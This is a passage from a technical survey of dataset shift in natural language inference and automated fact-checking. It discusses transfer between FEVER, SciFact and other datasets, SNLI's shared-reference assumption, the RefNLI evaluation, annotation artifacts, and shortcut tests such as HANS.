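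Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, show with a simple example how λ depends on telling the domains apart. Source inputs are numbers between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −½. Target inputs are numbers between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 1½. A classifier that answers 1 between −½ and 1½ is always right, so λ = 0. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input makes both sets fill the range from 0 to 1, which reduces the divergence to zero. But their labels are then opposite everywhere, so every classifier's source and target error rates add up to 1.

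Differences in label proportions also cause trouble for a popular remedy for covariate shift, which is to train a network to represent the two domains in the same way. If captions and retrieved sentences looked identical to a classifier, it would have to answer "neutral" equally often for both. When a third of the captions and 90% of the retrieved sentences are neutral, its error rates on the two must add up to at least 57%. In Zhao and colleagues' digit-recognition experiments, accuracy on the target images rose quickly at first and then declined as this kind of training continued.

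Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound that replaces λ with the share of inputs on which the two domains' labelling rules disagree, taken from whichever domain has the smaller share. For SNLI and verification, one could estimate this share from how often SNLI's conventions would give a claim-evidence pair the wrong label. This share measures concept shift directly and doesn't depend on what the model can distinguish.

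### Transfer between fact-checking datasets

The BERT model that did badly on unfamiliar fact-checking datasets was part of a larger experiment in *Investigating Zero- and Few-shot Generalization in Fact Verification*. Pan, Zhang and Kan made 11 datasets from eight sources by pairing some claims with evidence of different lengths. They trained RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, on each dataset and tested it on all the others. Eight of the datasets have all three labels, and the table gives macro-F1 for the five of those with shorter evidence. The figures on the diagonal are for training and testing on the same dataset.

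| Training data (number of claims) | FEVER | VitaminC | Climate-FEVER | SciFact | PubHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (145,327) | 89.3 | 62.1 | 48.7 | 56.2 | 21.6 |
| VitaminC (370,653) | 65.3 | 86.8 | 44.4 | 50.6 | 22.0 |
| Climate-FEVER (6,140) | 24.5 | 20.3 | 62.5 | 39.4 | 8.5 |
| SciFact (868) | 24.5 | 29.2 | 32.5 | 54.3 | 4.5 |
| PubHealth (8,370) | 34.4 | 30.7 | 24.2 | 42.0 | 72.1 |

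Across the eight three-label datasets, models trained on the best source dataset for each target scored 20.8% lower on average than models trained on the target. This figure appears to be relative to the score from training on the target, since the average drop is about 16 points. It is a favourable estimate of transfer, because choosing the best source requires results on the target, which someone with no labelled target data wouldn't have.

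The drop varied widely between datasets. PubHealth, a set of health claims mostly from fact-checking websites, lost 50 points, and without it the average drop would be between 11 and 12 points. Only 4% of PubHealth's claims are NEI, compared with 26% of FEVER's training claims, so label shift probably explains part of the drop. When Pan and colleagues removed the NEI claims from both training and testing, the FEVER-trained model's score rose from 21.6 to 58.3 on PubHealth and from 56.2 to 87.4 on SciFact. Removing a label makes any task easier, but random guessing improves by only about 17 points when three equal classes become two, so much of the difficulty lies in deciding whether evidence is informative.

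The type of claim seemed to matter as well. Pan and colleagues call the claims in FEVER and VitaminC artificial because crowdworkers wrote them for the datasets. The other three datasets in the table contain natural claims, which came from the internet or from experts. Models trained on natural claims lost an average of 72% of the in-domain score when tested on artificial claims, and 56% on other natural claims. Models trained on artificial claims lost only 36.9% on natural ones. This is surprising, since one would expect training on natural claims to prepare a model better for other natural claims.

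The artificial datasets are also far larger, so Pan and colleagues repeated the experiment with 800 training examples from each dataset. The advantage of artificial claims disappeared, and they concluded that dataset size explained much of it. But this test is too weak to show whether claim type matters, because many of the models had learned almost nothing. The model trained on 800 FEVER examples scored 16.7 on FEVER, the score a model gets by always giving the same answer when three classes are equally common. It scored 19.6 on SciFact and 24.6 on PubHealth, close to what it would get by always answering "supported", the most common label in FEVER's training data. The model trained on 800 Climate-FEVER examples likewise seems to have answered NEI almost every time. The experiment shows that this model and training method needed more than 800 examples, and that a model trained on too few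 may learn only which label is most common.

Complete fact-checking systems have similar problems in more recent tests. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, ran nine models on four datasets. SANCTUARY, the runner-up in the 2025 AVeriTeC competition, did best on SciFact, with a macro-F1 of 0.70. It scored about 0.31 on ClimateCheck, which pairs climate claims from social media with a collection of 394,269 scientific abstracts. SANCTUARY's first five results included 65% of the relevant abstracts on SciFact but only 12% on ClimateCheck, so its classifier often had no useful evidence. Supplying gold evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points, depending on the model. Shift therefore harms retrieval as well as classification, so a drop in a system's final score doesn't show how much of the loss the classifier caused.

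### When the wrong dataset does better

In the transfer matrix, the model trained on FEVER scored 56.15 on SciFact, higher than the 54.27 scored by the model trained on SciFact's own data. This result seems to contradict the idea that dataset shift is harmful.

The difference is too small to mean much, because accuracy on the test's 321 claims has a standard error of nearly three points. But even equal accuracy needs explaining, since FEVER's claims are about popular Wikipedia topics and SciFact's are about biomedical research.

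The FEVER-trained model probably did better mainly because FEVER has over 145,000 training claims, while SciFact has only 868. The SciFact-trained model had an F1 of just 18.5 on refuted claims, so it had barely learned to recognise a refutation. Because this compares a large amount of unsuitable data with a very small amount of suitable data, shift can still lower accuracy even if the model trained on the unsuitable data does better.

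Ben-David and colleagues analysed this trade-off for a learner that minimises a weighted average of its errors on the target and source training data, αε_T + (1 − α)ε_S. Relying on the source data introduces an error of at most (1 − α)(½d(S, T) + λ), which shrinks as α approaches 1. But relying on a small target sample makes the learner more likely to fit chance patterns in it. The best α is often between 0 and 1, as they found in an experiment on classifying product reviews as positive or negative.

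Another result from Pan and colleagues fits this analysis, although they trained on the two datasets in sequence instead of weighting them. The FEVER-trained model's score rose from 56.15 to 76.39 after further training on 150 SciFact examples, 50 for each label. A model trained only on those 150 examples scored 33.38. Most of what the FEVER-trained model had learned was evidently useful for SciFact, and it needed only a little SciFact data to adjust.

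Training on SciFact's own data can also produce much better results than 54.27. In *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification*, Kumar (2026) trained four newer or more specialised models on 1,008 SciFact examples, and their macro-F1 on SciFact was between 86 and 88. These scores are partly inflated because, in the data Kumar used, the evidence field is empty for every NEI claim and filled for every other claim. A model can therefore identify NEI without reading any text, and all four models had an F1 of 100 on that label. But they also scored between 73 and 79 on refuted claims, which can't be identified this way, so the older model's low score wasn't inevitable.

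Kumar then tested these models on HealthVer, a dataset of health claims whose NEI pairs contain relevant but inconclusive evidence. The models' macro-F1 fell to between 32 and 44. In the other direction, Mistral-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter language model, scored 69.3 on SciFact after training on 1,008 HealthVer examples, slightly more than its 65.2 on HealthVer. Kumar argues that the empty evidence fields must be the cause, because an ordinary shift would have harmed transfer in both directions.

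The argument from asymmetry is weak because HealthVer is a harder test. Compared with training and testing on the same dataset, Mistral-7B scored 20.8 points lower on HealthVer when trained on SciFact and 19.1 points lower on SciFact when trained on HealthVer. The loss is therefore about the same in both directions.

The scores for each label are better evidence for Kumar's explanation. Training Mistral-7B on SciFact instead of HealthVer lowered its F1 on HealthVer by 11 points for supported claims, 9 for refuted claims and 43 for NEI. The model lost most on relevant but inconclusive evidence, which never appeared with the NEI label in its SciFact training data.

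## What "neutral" and "contradiction" mean when the evidence may concern something else

Whether two sentences contradict each other often depends on whether they are about the same thing. Suppose the premise is "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and the hypothesis is "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean". They contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, but if they could describe different sinkings, both may be true and the pair is neutral. Bowman and colleagues used this example to explain a problem with older NLI datasets, which didn't specify whether to assume the same event, so two careful annotators could label the same pair differently. They wanted every pair in SNLI to have one correct label, so they needed a single rule.

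SNLI was built on reference determinacy, the assumption that the premise and hypothesis are about the same people, things and events. Retrieved evidence may be about different ones, so Premise 1 of the argument for transfer is in doubt wherever SNLI's labels depend on this assumption.

### Why SNLI assumes a shared scene

Either rule would have caused problems. Without reference determinacy, the first boat sentence means only that some boat sank in the Pacific, and the second that some boat sank in the Atlantic. One boat can't have sunk in both oceans, but both sentences are true if two different boats sank. Most descriptions of particular events can both be true in the same way. Bowman and colleagues therefore expected that a dataset without the assumption would contain contradictions only where a sentence made a general claim, such as that no boat has ever sunk in the Atlantic.

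Entailment depends less on the assumption. A description of men playing soccer entails "Some men are playing a sport" whether or not the two writers meant the same men, because ∃x (P(x) and Q(x)) guarantees ∃x P(x). The assumption matters mainly when the hypothesis refers to something specific. For example, "A tourist visited New York" entails "A tourist visited the city" only if the city is New York.

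But applying reference determinacy to every pair gives strange results. If two sentences must describe the same event, "I had a sandwich for lunch today" contradicts "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court", because one event can't be both a lunch and an appointment. Yet both sentences could easily be true, and nobody would normally use one to disprove the other.

Bowman and colleagues used photo captions to make the assumption feel natural. A worker who reads that a dog is lying in the grass can assume it is the most prominent dog in the photo, and probably the only one, and write something false about that dog. The labels still depend on the imagined photo. In one development pair, the premise is "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" and the hypothesis describes a man driving down a lonely road. All five annotators labeled the pair a contradiction.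 Without the assumption that both sentences describe the same photo, they are probably about different drivers on different roads.

Williams and colleagues had no photos to rely on when they built MultiNLI, and they worried that abstract texts such as government documents would bring back the old disagreements. They asked workers to write sentences about "the situation or event in the line", and to their surprise this was enough to avoid the problem. All five annotators agreed on 58.2% of the pairs they checked, almost the same share as for SNLI. But high agreement only shows that the annotators shared a convention, which may not suit fact-checking even if it suits dataset building.

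Contradictions are very rare when nobody writes them on purpose. Chen, Buthpitiya and colleagues (2022), in *PropSegmEnt*, collected news articles about the same event and Wikipedia pages about the same subject, split their sentences into single statements, and had raters compare each statement with another document from the same group. Only 0.2% of the labels were contradictions. The researchers suggest that this is partly because raters found it hard to establish that two passages referred to the same thing. This fits what Bowman and colleagues expected, but another reason is that two honest accounts of the same subject seldom conflict.

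### What counts as a refutation in FEVER

The standard for contradiction is different in FEVER. Thorne and colleagues did not want annotators to label the claim "Shakira is Canadian" as "refuted" based only on a sentence calling her Colombian. They wanted more explicit evidence, such as a sentence stating that she was denied Canadian citizenship.

Unlike in the boat example, both sentences here name Shakira and clearly refer to the same person. The question is whether being Colombian rules out being Canadian. An SNLI contradiction therefore requires that the sentences be about the same thing and that their descriptions of it exclude each other. An annotator picturing a single scene may too readily assume that both conditions hold.

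Evidence refutes a claim if the two give the same subject different values for a relation that allows only one. A person has only one birthplace, for example, but can have several citizenships. FEVER's guidelines applied this idea case by case. Annotators could not reject a claim that someone was a lawyer just because the person's page began by calling them an actor. To refute a claim that someone appeared in a film, annotators needed evidence that the person was born after its release or first acted well after it.

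FEVER is less strict about reference. Its claims have to name their subject, but its evidence sentences often don't. The guidelines let annotators count "He is one of the best-selling music artists of all time" as support for the claim that Frank Sinatra is a musician, because they know whose page it is. Thorne and colleagues describe a similar problem with the claim "David Beckham was with United". A sentence about Beckham playing for Manchester United supports it only if "United" means the football club and not, say, the airline. Annotators could usually tell from the page, but the dataset doesn't record when they relied on a page's title to decide what a word referred to. A classifier that sees only the sentences therefore learns from labels that assume the claim and evidence are about the same thing, much as it would from SNLI.

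### Three situations with the same label

The label "neutral", or NEI in verification, covers at least three situations that a fact-checker would want to tell apart.

| Situation | Claim | Evidence | Why it doesn't settle the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related but insufficient | Shakira is Canadian. | A sentence calls her a Colombian singer. | She could be a citizen of both countries. |
| Irrelevant | Wales has a large region rich in coal deposits. | Explorers have found signs of rare-earth elements in an unnamed place. | Coal is not a rare-earth element, so the place doesn't matter. |
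| Ambiguous in reference | Sabbir Khan made his directorial debut in 2001. | "He" made his directorial debut in 2009. | It refutes the claim if "he" is Khan and has no bearing on it otherwise. |

These situations call for different abilities. To judge the sentence about Shakira, a model has to know which facts exclude each other. To reject the one about rare-earth elements, it has to notice that the subject has changed despite the shared word "deposits". No model can settle the claim about Khan from the sentence alone, but the title of the page it comes from might settle it.

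Thorne and colleagues found that a model trained with random Wikipedia sentences as evidence for NEI claims tended to mistake related but uninformative sentences for support or refutation. *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* (2023) argues that popular NLI datasets have a similar weakness because they combine "true neutral" and "conflicting neutral" pairs under the single label "neutral", which makes ambiguity hard to measure.

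### Testing models on sentences from the wrong page

Chen, Malaviya and colleagues built the RefNLI test set to find out how NLI models treat evidence that may concern something else. They took claims from the development and test sets of FEVER and VitaminC and retrieved ten Wikipedia passages for each claim using BM25, a standard method that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. A RoBERTa model trained on a mixture of NLI datasets then compared each sentence in those passages with the claim.

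Sentences from pages about other subjects should rarely support or refute a claim. On FEVER's development claims, however, the model labelled many of these sentences contradictions and far fewer entailments. To see how often these labels were wrong, Chen and colleagues randomly sampled sentences from the wrong pages that the model had labelled entailment or contradiction.

One researcher labelled each pair and another checked the label. They imagined that a language model had made the claim and asked whether the evidence would justify telling a user that it was true, that it was false, or neither. They could use common knowledge and search the web. They chose "ambiguous" if the evidence might support or refute the claim depending on whom or what it referred to, such as when it gave only a surname that could belong to someone else. Three of the researchers separately labelled a subset of 102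 claims, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.83.

Of the 1,143 pairs, 905 were neutral, 135 ambiguous, 66 contradictions and 37 entailments. RoBERTa therefore labeled at most 9% of them correctly. It also mislabeled some of the informative pairs. For example, it labeled a sentence listing television performances of "Same Old Love" as contradicting the claim that "Same Old Love" is a work of music.

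Chen and colleagues then trained T5-large, another language model, on different NLI datasets and tested each version on RefNLI. They also tested Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a general-purpose model from Google, with eight worked examples in its prompt. The published scores cover 1,008 pairs, so they leave out the ambiguous ones. The last column of the table, calculated from the other columns and the published precision for neutral, covers the 103 pairs in which the evidence supported or refuted the claim.

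| Training data | Recall on neutral | Recall on contradiction | Precision on contradiction | Precision on entailment | Informative pairs called neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 22.0% | 93.9% | 8.4% | 50.8% | 6% |
| MultiNLI | 42.2% | 93.9% | 10.9% | 62.7% | 7% |
| ANLI | 67.0% | 90.9% | 19.0% | 38.8% | 7% |
| VitaminC | 67.4% | 83.3% | 19.6% | 29.0% | 11% |
| FEVER | 66.7% | 13.6% | 6.3% | 12.7% | 62% |
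| All five | 53.9% | 92.4% | 15.8% | 25.8% | 5% |
| Gemini (prompted) | 90.5% | 59.1% | 36.8% | 56.6% | 29% |

The SNLI model predicted "contradiction" 738 times and was right 62 times. It labeled about 675 of the 905 neutral pairs as contradictions, but only about 30 as entailments. One would expect this pattern from a model that treats the claim and the evidence as describing the same thing, because unrelated descriptions then conflict much more often than one follows from the other.

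The SNLI model was much better at recognising support than contradiction. Chen and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a model scores a label higher on a random pair with that label than on a random pair without it, so 50% is chance. The SNLI model scored 96.7% for entailment, the highest of any version, but only 72.2% for contradiction. SNLI's "entailment" therefore seems to match "supported" fairly well, and the mismatch is mostly between its "contradiction" and "refuted".

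Training on the other datasets led to similar errors but fewer of them. MultiNLI gave better results than SNLI, but recall on neutral was still only 42%. ANLI and VitaminC raised this to 67% while keeping most of the recall on contradictions. Chen and colleagues note that ANLI's annotators may have been the least bound by reference determinacy, but they don't claim that this explains its success, because the datasets differ in many other ways. Adding ANLI also doesn't appear to help in every case, since removing it from the mixture of five raised recall on neutral from 54% to 71%.

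### Why FEVER's 67% is misleading

The model trained on FEVER barely distinguished neutral pairs from informative ones, even though its recall on neutral was about as high as that of the models trained on ANLI or VitaminC. It labeled 67% of the neutral pairs neutral, but also 62% of the informative pairs. Its AUROC for neutral was 57.7%, compared with 91.7% for the ANLI model. It also found only 9 of the 66 contradictions.

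This is surprising because many of RefNLI's claims came from FEVER. Chen and colleagues don't explain the result. One possibility is that FEVER's gold evidence comes from the right page and its NEI evidence from somewhere else, so a model can learn to recognise the kinds of sentences in each group without learning what makes evidence sufficient. RefNLI contains no sentences from the right page, so this shortcut would help little there. The test can't confirm this explanation, but it shows that training on fact-checking data is not enough by itself.

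Recall on neutral should therefore never be the only measure of a remedy. A program that labeled all 1,008 pairs "neutral" would never verify a claim, yet it would have 100% recall on neutral and 90% accuracy.

### How far the error rates generalise

RefNLI does not show how often an SNLI model misclassifies an ordinary retrieved sentence, because it leaves out the sentences that RoBERTa correctly classified as uninformative. Suppose RoBERTa misclassified one uninformative sentence in five and the SNLI model got all the others right. The SNLI model's recall on all uninformative sentences would then be 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.22, or 84%. The real figure is probably lower, since the SNLI model must make some mistakes that RoBERTa doesn't, but it could easily be far above 22%.

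The selection also affects the comparison between models. A model similar to RoBERTa will tend to misclassify the same neutral pairs and recognise the same contradictions, and the test includes no contradictions that RoBERTa had labelled neutral. Such a model would therefore tend to have low recall on neutral pairs and high recall on contradictions, as most of the T5 models do. Gemini may do better on neutral pairs partly because it differs more from RoBERTa.

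RefNLI is also of little use for studying same-document negatives, the uninformative sentences around the real evidence, because Chen and colleagues excluded the page with the gold evidence. Those sentences are usually about the right person or event, so they test whether a model can recognise insufficient evidence more than whether it can resolve a reference.

Even so, the differences between training sets are too large to dismiss. All the T5 models were tested on the same 905 neutral pairs, and the 95% confidence interval for the SNLI model's recall on them is only about 3 points either way. The estimates for contradictions are less certain because there were only 66 contradiction pairs. For instance, the interval for the FEVER model's recall on these pairs runs from about 5% to 23%.

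### Removing pairs that depend on the assumption

If reference determinacy in the training data causes these errors, removing the pairs that depend on it should help. Chen and colleagues tried this on the mixture of all five datasets. They had no labels showing which pairs depended on the assumption, so they used shared words as a guide. For each entailment or contradiction pair, they calculated the Jaccard similarity

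J = (number of different words in both sentences) / (number of different words in either sentence)

and discarded the pair if J was 0.15 or less. They then resampled the neutral pairs to keep the labels balanced.

The race-car sentences share only the word "a" out of 17 different words, so J is about 0.06 and the filter removes the pair. It would also remove the pair about Ginsburg and the sandwich, which have no words in common. But the boat sentences share six of their eight different words, so J is 0.75 and the filter would keep them as a contradiction, even though that label depends entirely on there being only one boat. Shared words are therefore a poor guide when similar sentences describe different events, which is common in retrieved evidence because retrieval favours shared words.

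| Measure on RefNLI | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on neutral | 53.9% | 69.1% |
| Precision on contradiction | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Recall on contradiction | 92.4% | 84.8% |
| AUROC for contradiction | 90.9% | 91.2% |

These figures imply that false contradictions fell from 326 to 220, while the real contradictions the model missed rose from 5 to 10. Precision on entailment also appears to have improved, from 25.8% to 32.3%, though the published table repeats some of the contradiction figures in the entailment row.

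Filtering clearly made the model less likely to predict "contradiction", but it may not have made the model better at distinguishing contradictions from other pairs, since AUROC hardly changed. Requiring a higher score before predicting "contradiction" could have produced most of the gain in precision without any new training.

The results also don't show that the filter worked for the intended reason. Chen and colleagues don't compare it with removing the same number of pairs at random. Leaving MultiNLI out of the mixture did slightly better than filtering on three of the four measures, with a recall of 71.9% on neutral and a precision of 22.3% and recall of 90.9% on contradiction. Its AUROC was lower, at 89.6%. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that reference determinacy causes false contradictions.

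### Disagreement between annotators

If the right label depends on an unstated assumption about reference, annotators who receive no instructions about it should disagree. ChaosNLI offers a test of this, because its 100 annotators per pair were not explicitly told to assume shared reference. Chen and colleagues examined 500 of its pairs from SNLI and 500 from MultiNLI, and judged the reference ambiguous in about 47% of the SNLI pairs and 46% of the MultiNLI pairs. Most annotators chose neutral more often when the reference was ambiguous, and entailment or contradiction more often when it was clear.

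This suggests that some of SNLI's original labels depend on the imagined photo. Chen and colleagues go further and argue that ambiguous reference makes people disagree more, particularly about whether a pair is neutral or a contradiction. They base this on correlations between the numbers of votes for different labels. They take a strongly negative correlation to mean that annotators could tell two labels apart. Across all the SNLI pairs, the correlation was −0.08 between contradiction and neutral, much weaker than the −0.63 between entailment and neutral.

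However, their breakdown by ambiguity shows the opposite pattern. For SNLI, the correlation between contradiction and neutral was −0.61 when the reference was ambiguous and −0.23 when it was clear. For MultiNLI, it was −0.25 and −0.03. By their own reading, this means annotators separated the two labels better when the reference was ambiguous.

The correlation between neutral and contradiction votes is also unsuitable for measuring disagreement, because it shows how votes vary from one pair to the next rather than how much annotators disagree about any one pair. The votes for each pair add up to 100, so if nobody chooses entailment, every extra vote for neutral is one fewer for contradiction. The correlation is then −1 even if the annotators split almost evenly on every pair.

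Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, provide better evidence, because they looked for the source of disagreement in each pair. They studied about 500 MultiNLI pairs, chosen because the original annotators had disagreed. In one premise, Nur Jahan's father served as Mughal Prime Minister, while in the hypothesis her husband, Jahangir, held the post. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences refer to the same Prime Minister, but neutral if the two men could have served at different times. Of 100 annotators, 45 chose neutral, 31 contradiction and 24 entailment.

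Uncertain reference contributed to the disagreement in 75 of the pairs, or about 15%. Inferences that were likely but not certain contributed to 165, and the meanings of particular words to 124. Reference is therefore not the main source of disagreement, at least in MultiNLI. The 15% share is much lower than the 46% Chen and colleagues found, probably because annotators can agree on a label even when a reference is ambiguous.

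*From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that differing labels like these often mean that a sentence has several plausible interpretations, so they aren't necessarily mistakes. For a fact-checker, this is a reason to look for more context before giving a verdict, because a majority vote for "contradiction" isn't enough to safely call a claim false.

### Newer models and explicit instructions

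Developers who use large language models as judges can instruct them not to assume that the claim and the evidence are about the same thing. The prompt in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) includes a rule that a passage can neither support nor refute the claim if it is about something else with the same name, as when one is about a planet and the other about a chemical element. The model must also label each passage as supporting, partial, refuting or irrelevant, which separates insufficient evidence from evidence about the wrong subject.

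Uninformative evidence remains difficult, however. Usmanova and colleagues tested fact-checking systems and found that about 30% of the errors they sampled on Climate-FEVER came from confusing NEI with "refutes", in either direction. On AVeriTeC, the models answered "refutes" too often.

In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of uninformative evidence more directly. They tested a nine-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen 3.5 on 193 claims from FEVER and its adversarial successor, FEVER 2.0, and 100 from AVeriTeC. At first, the system could search only small collections made from the annotated evidence. For 39 of the 65 NEI claims from the two FEVER datasets, these collections contained nothing on the subject, so the model only had to recognise that the passages were irrelevant. When the system could search all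 of Wikipedia, it could find passages that were related to those claims but might not settle them. Accuracy fell substantially, mostly on NEI claims.

Some of these apparent errors may be correct verdicts, because Wikipedia sometimes contains evidence that FEVER's annotators missed. The model is also small by current standards. But the result fits the distinction between irrelevant and insufficient evidence, since a model can be good at filtering out text about another subject and still reach verdicts that text about the right subject doesn't support.

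The same system sometimes made the opposite mistake. Across all three datasets, it labeled 33 claims NEI even though it had retrieved all the annotated evidence for a definite verdict. In 15 of these cases, the model itself did not reach a definite verdict. In the other 18 it did, but automatic checks meant to prevent unsupported answers replaced that verdict with NEI. Rules that make a system more cautious about uninformative evidence can therefore also make it discard evidence that settles the claim.

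## Cues in SNLI that predict the label without inference

Premise 2 of the argument for transfer is that a model that does well on SNLI has learned to judge entailment. This doesn't follow if the model can get the labels right in an easier way, and Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) showed in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that it can. SNLI's workers tended to choose different words for true, possible and false captions, so a model can learn to predict the label from these word choices without inference. Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns, which come from how people wrote the dataset, annotation artifacts.

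### How the writing task creates cues

One SNLI premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". The entailed hypothesis refers to the woman and the men as "at least three people". The neutral one adds that she is selling the sticks to help provide for her family, and the contradictory one states that she is "not taking money" for them.

These cues come from quick ways to write the sentences. To write a true sentence, a worker can make the caption vaguer, changing a dog to an animal or a guitar to an instrument. To write one that might be true, the worker can add a motive or a detail that the caption doesn't mention. To write a false one, the worker can deny the whole scene with "nobody" or say the people in it are sleeping, which rules out almost anything else they might be doing.

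The strength of a word as a cue for a label is the share of hypotheses containing the word that have that label, p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word). If the word were unrelated to the label, this share would be about a third. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, calculated these shares from 133,629 of SNLI's training pairs.

| Label | Word | Occurrences | Share with this label |
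|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Humans | 128 | 95% |
| Entailment | least | 78 | 92% |
| Neutral | tall | 418 | 85% |
| Neutral | vacation | 141 | 94% |
| Contradiction | sleeping | 1,747 | 84% |
| Contradiction | Nobody | 592 | 93% |
| Contradiction | couch | 477 | 81% |

The examples in the instructions may have suggested some of these words. The example of a true caption mentioned animals and the outdoors, both of which became cues for entailment, and the example of a false caption mentioned a couch. Length is also a cue. About half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments.

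Some of these cues, such as "couch", depend on reference determinacy. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) explains that SNLI treats a caption as describing everything important in the scene, so anything the caption omits counts as absent. It is therefore hard to tell how much of a model's failure comes from artifacts and how much from the shared-scene assumption.

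### Guessing the label without the premise

To measure how well the cues predict the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses single words and pairs of adjacent words, on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, the corresponding figures were 53.9% and 35.4%.

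In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets with a neural network. It scored 69.0% on SNLI, but on four of the datasets it did no better than always guessing the most common label. One of the four, Multiple Premise Entailment, uses captions from Flickr30k, as SNLI does, but its hypotheses are simplified versions of existing captions. This suggests that the cues come from asking people to write a hypothesis for a given label, not from the captions. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a classifier has much less to learn from in that dataset's roughly 10,000 pairs.

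A high score without the premise isn't always a sign of artifacts. On a dataset about the properties of people and things in a sentence, a network that saw only the hypothesis scored 86.6% against a baseline of 65.4%, partly because it could guess that experts are sentient and a campaign isn't.

To test whether models use these cues, Gururangan and colleagues divided SNLI's test pairs into "easy" ones, which fastText had labelled correctly without the premise, and "hard" ones, which it had mislabelled. They then tested three models that take both sentences as input.

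| Model | All pairs | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% |

They concluded that the models "rely heavily on annotation artifacts". But the hard pairs are by definition the ones fastText got wrong, so a model that used only the same cues would get almost all of them wrong too. Decomposable attention got 69.4% of them right, which it could do only by using the premise. The hard pairs probably also include a higher proportion of ambiguous and mislabelled pairs, so even a model that ignored the cues might do worse on them.

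*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tested this more directly by taking pairs that a model could label without the premise and editing the premise so that the correct label changed. Models trained on both sentences still used the premise, even when the hypothesis contained strong cues for the old label. A follow-up on more tasks and datasets, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that models sometimes rely on one part of the input, depending on the task and the data.

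Newer models need cues less because they can do NLI without training on a particular dataset. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) deleted all the nouns from MultiNLI pairs, which makes many of them impossible to judge properly. A RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI kept 72% of its above-chance accuracy, GPT-4o kept 56% and Mistral Large 3 kept 36%. On ANLI's adversarial pairs, all the systems kept only about a quarter. But on RTE, an older NLI dataset, GPT-4o kept 48% and RoBERTa only 19%, so training on a dataset doesn't always make a model more dependent on the words left after the nouns are deleted.

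### Matching words without understanding the sentence

A model can also use both sentences without doing inference, by checking whether the hypothesis repeats the premise's words. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. If the classes are balanced, a model that answers "entailment" for every such hypothesis will be right in about 96% of those cases.

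*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a test called HANS to detect this shortcut. It contains 30,000 pairs generated from templates, and every hypothesis reuses words from its premise. Only half of the hypotheses follow from their premises. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't entail "The doctor paid the actor".

McCoy and colleagues tested models trained on MultiNLI on the HANS dataset. BERT, which scored 84% on MultiNLI itself, correctly labeled at least 95% of the entailed pairs in HANS. On non-entailed pairs, its accuracy was only 16% when the hypothesis reordered words from the premise and 4% when it was an unbroken stretch of the premise. Decomposable attention labeled no more than 3% of the non-entailed pairs correctly. Crowdworkers scored 75% on entailed pairs and 77% on non-entailed pairs, so people found the test difficult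 but showed no bias toward entailment.

BERT learned the distinction after training on 30,000 more pairs built like those in HANS, and got every kind of pair right. MultiNLI alone provides little training signal for this, since 2,158 of its training pairs fit the word-overlap rule and only 261 break it. When *UNMASK* (2026) repeated the test, BERT scored only 9.5% on the non-entailed pairs with reordered words. Training designed to discourage shortcuts raised this to 54.3%, though the results varied widely from run to run.

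Models trained on SNLI often miss contradictions created by reversing who does what to whom. *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction* turned SNLI hypotheses such as "A woman is using a large umbrella" into "A woman is being used by a large umbrella". Decomposable attention correctly labelled 1.1% of these reversals as contradictions, and ESIM 1.4%. Training on such examples raised ESIM to 98.3%, but this doesn't show that it had learned grammar, because the examples introduced a new artifact. A model given only the hypotheses could identify 96% of the reversals, presumably because so many of them are absurd.

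A model needs to know what words mean as well as their order. In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) made each hypothesis by replacing one word or short phrase in a premise from SNLI's training set. For example, they changed "The man is holding a saxophone" to "The man is holding an electric guitar", which is a contradiction under SNLI's rules. All the new words occurred in the training set. People found these pairs easier than SNLI's own, with an estimated accuracy of 94.1% compared with 87.7%.

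| Model trained on SNLI | SNLI test | One-word replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 84.7% | 51.9% |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 86.0% | 62.2% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% |
| KIM (with WordNet) | 88.6% | 83.5% |

KIM's small drop shows that the other models failed mainly because they lacked knowledge of how words relate. ESIM was right 98.5% of the time when the two words had appeared in at least 100 training contradictions, but only 40.2% when they had appeared in none. Decomposable attention scored 85.0% on colours, which are common in captions, but 37.5% on nationalities, 15.2% on countries and 2.1% on ordinals such as "fifth" and "16th".

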